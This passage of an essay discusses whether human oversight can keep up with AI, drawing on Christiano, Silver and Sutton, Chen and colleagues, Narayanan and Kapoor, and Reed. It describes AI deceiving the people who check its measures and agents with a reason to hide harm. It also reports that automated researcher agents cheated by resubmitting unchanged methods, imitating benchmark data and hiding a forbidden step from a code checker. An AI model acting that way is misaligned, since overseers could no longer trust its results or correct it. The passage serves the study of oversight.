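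Christiano expects the same thing to happen across society. AI might reduce reported crime without preventing crime, or increase people's wealth on paper while they lose control over it. At first, people would notice the worst failures and improve the measures, but AI would also get better at satisfying the new ones, including by deceiving the people who check them. Each company would have a reason to use systems that raise its profits. People might gradually lose the ability to steer the outcome, without any single moment when everyone could see that something had gone wrong.

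Overseeing AI is itself a goal that is hard to measure. A developer can count the correct programs an AI system writes, but not the deceptions nobody has detected. Automated research could therefore improve AI's abilities faster than people's means of checking them. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because benchmarks for them already existed, and they contrast these with harder problems, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors or finding out what it really knows. They also cite an argument that automated researchers could be dangerous on such problems, because people would misjudge their work and miss errors.

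### Whether oversight can keep up

Silver and Sutton think developers can correct bad goals by trial and error too. An agent told to make paperclips wouldn't have to continue until it had used up the Earth's resources, because its reward could change as soon as people showed concern. They compare this to revising a target when people are seen gaming it, and admit that it doesn't guarantee success. The method depends on people noticing the harm while they can still reverse it. It also gives the agent a reason to prevent signs of concern, either by avoiding the harm or by hiding it.

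A second reply is that safety research can also benefit from trial and error. The ten problems that Chen and colleagues studied include deception and reward hacking, and the agents' methods reduced them using few resources. The methods also mostly worked when another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversations that didn't follow a fixed list of questions. These results are a counterexample to the idea that only dangerous abilities can be measured. But somebody first has to recognise a problem and build several good tests for it.

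The automated researchers needed supervision. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs, but other cheating may have gone undetected. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the program that checked their code.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on control over how people use AI. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that people can keep AI under control even if its goals are imperfect, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. In the keynote, Narayanan says that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be a disaster for democracy and human dignity, whatever the AI's goals, so governments should prevent it. He expects more and more human work to consist of evaluating AI and deciding what it should do. Their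 position answers Christiano directly, but it requires firms and governments to give up measurable gains for control that is much harder to measure.

Reed finds some comfort in the shortage of data. If AI has to learn most jobs by doing them in public, a company couldn't secretly develop a system that surpasses people at everything, and the rest of the world would have time to respond. But a system doesn't need to be good at everything to do great harm. Breaking into computers and persuading people both give quick feedback and need no slow physical experiments, so a shortage of data would do little to delay AI's progress at either.
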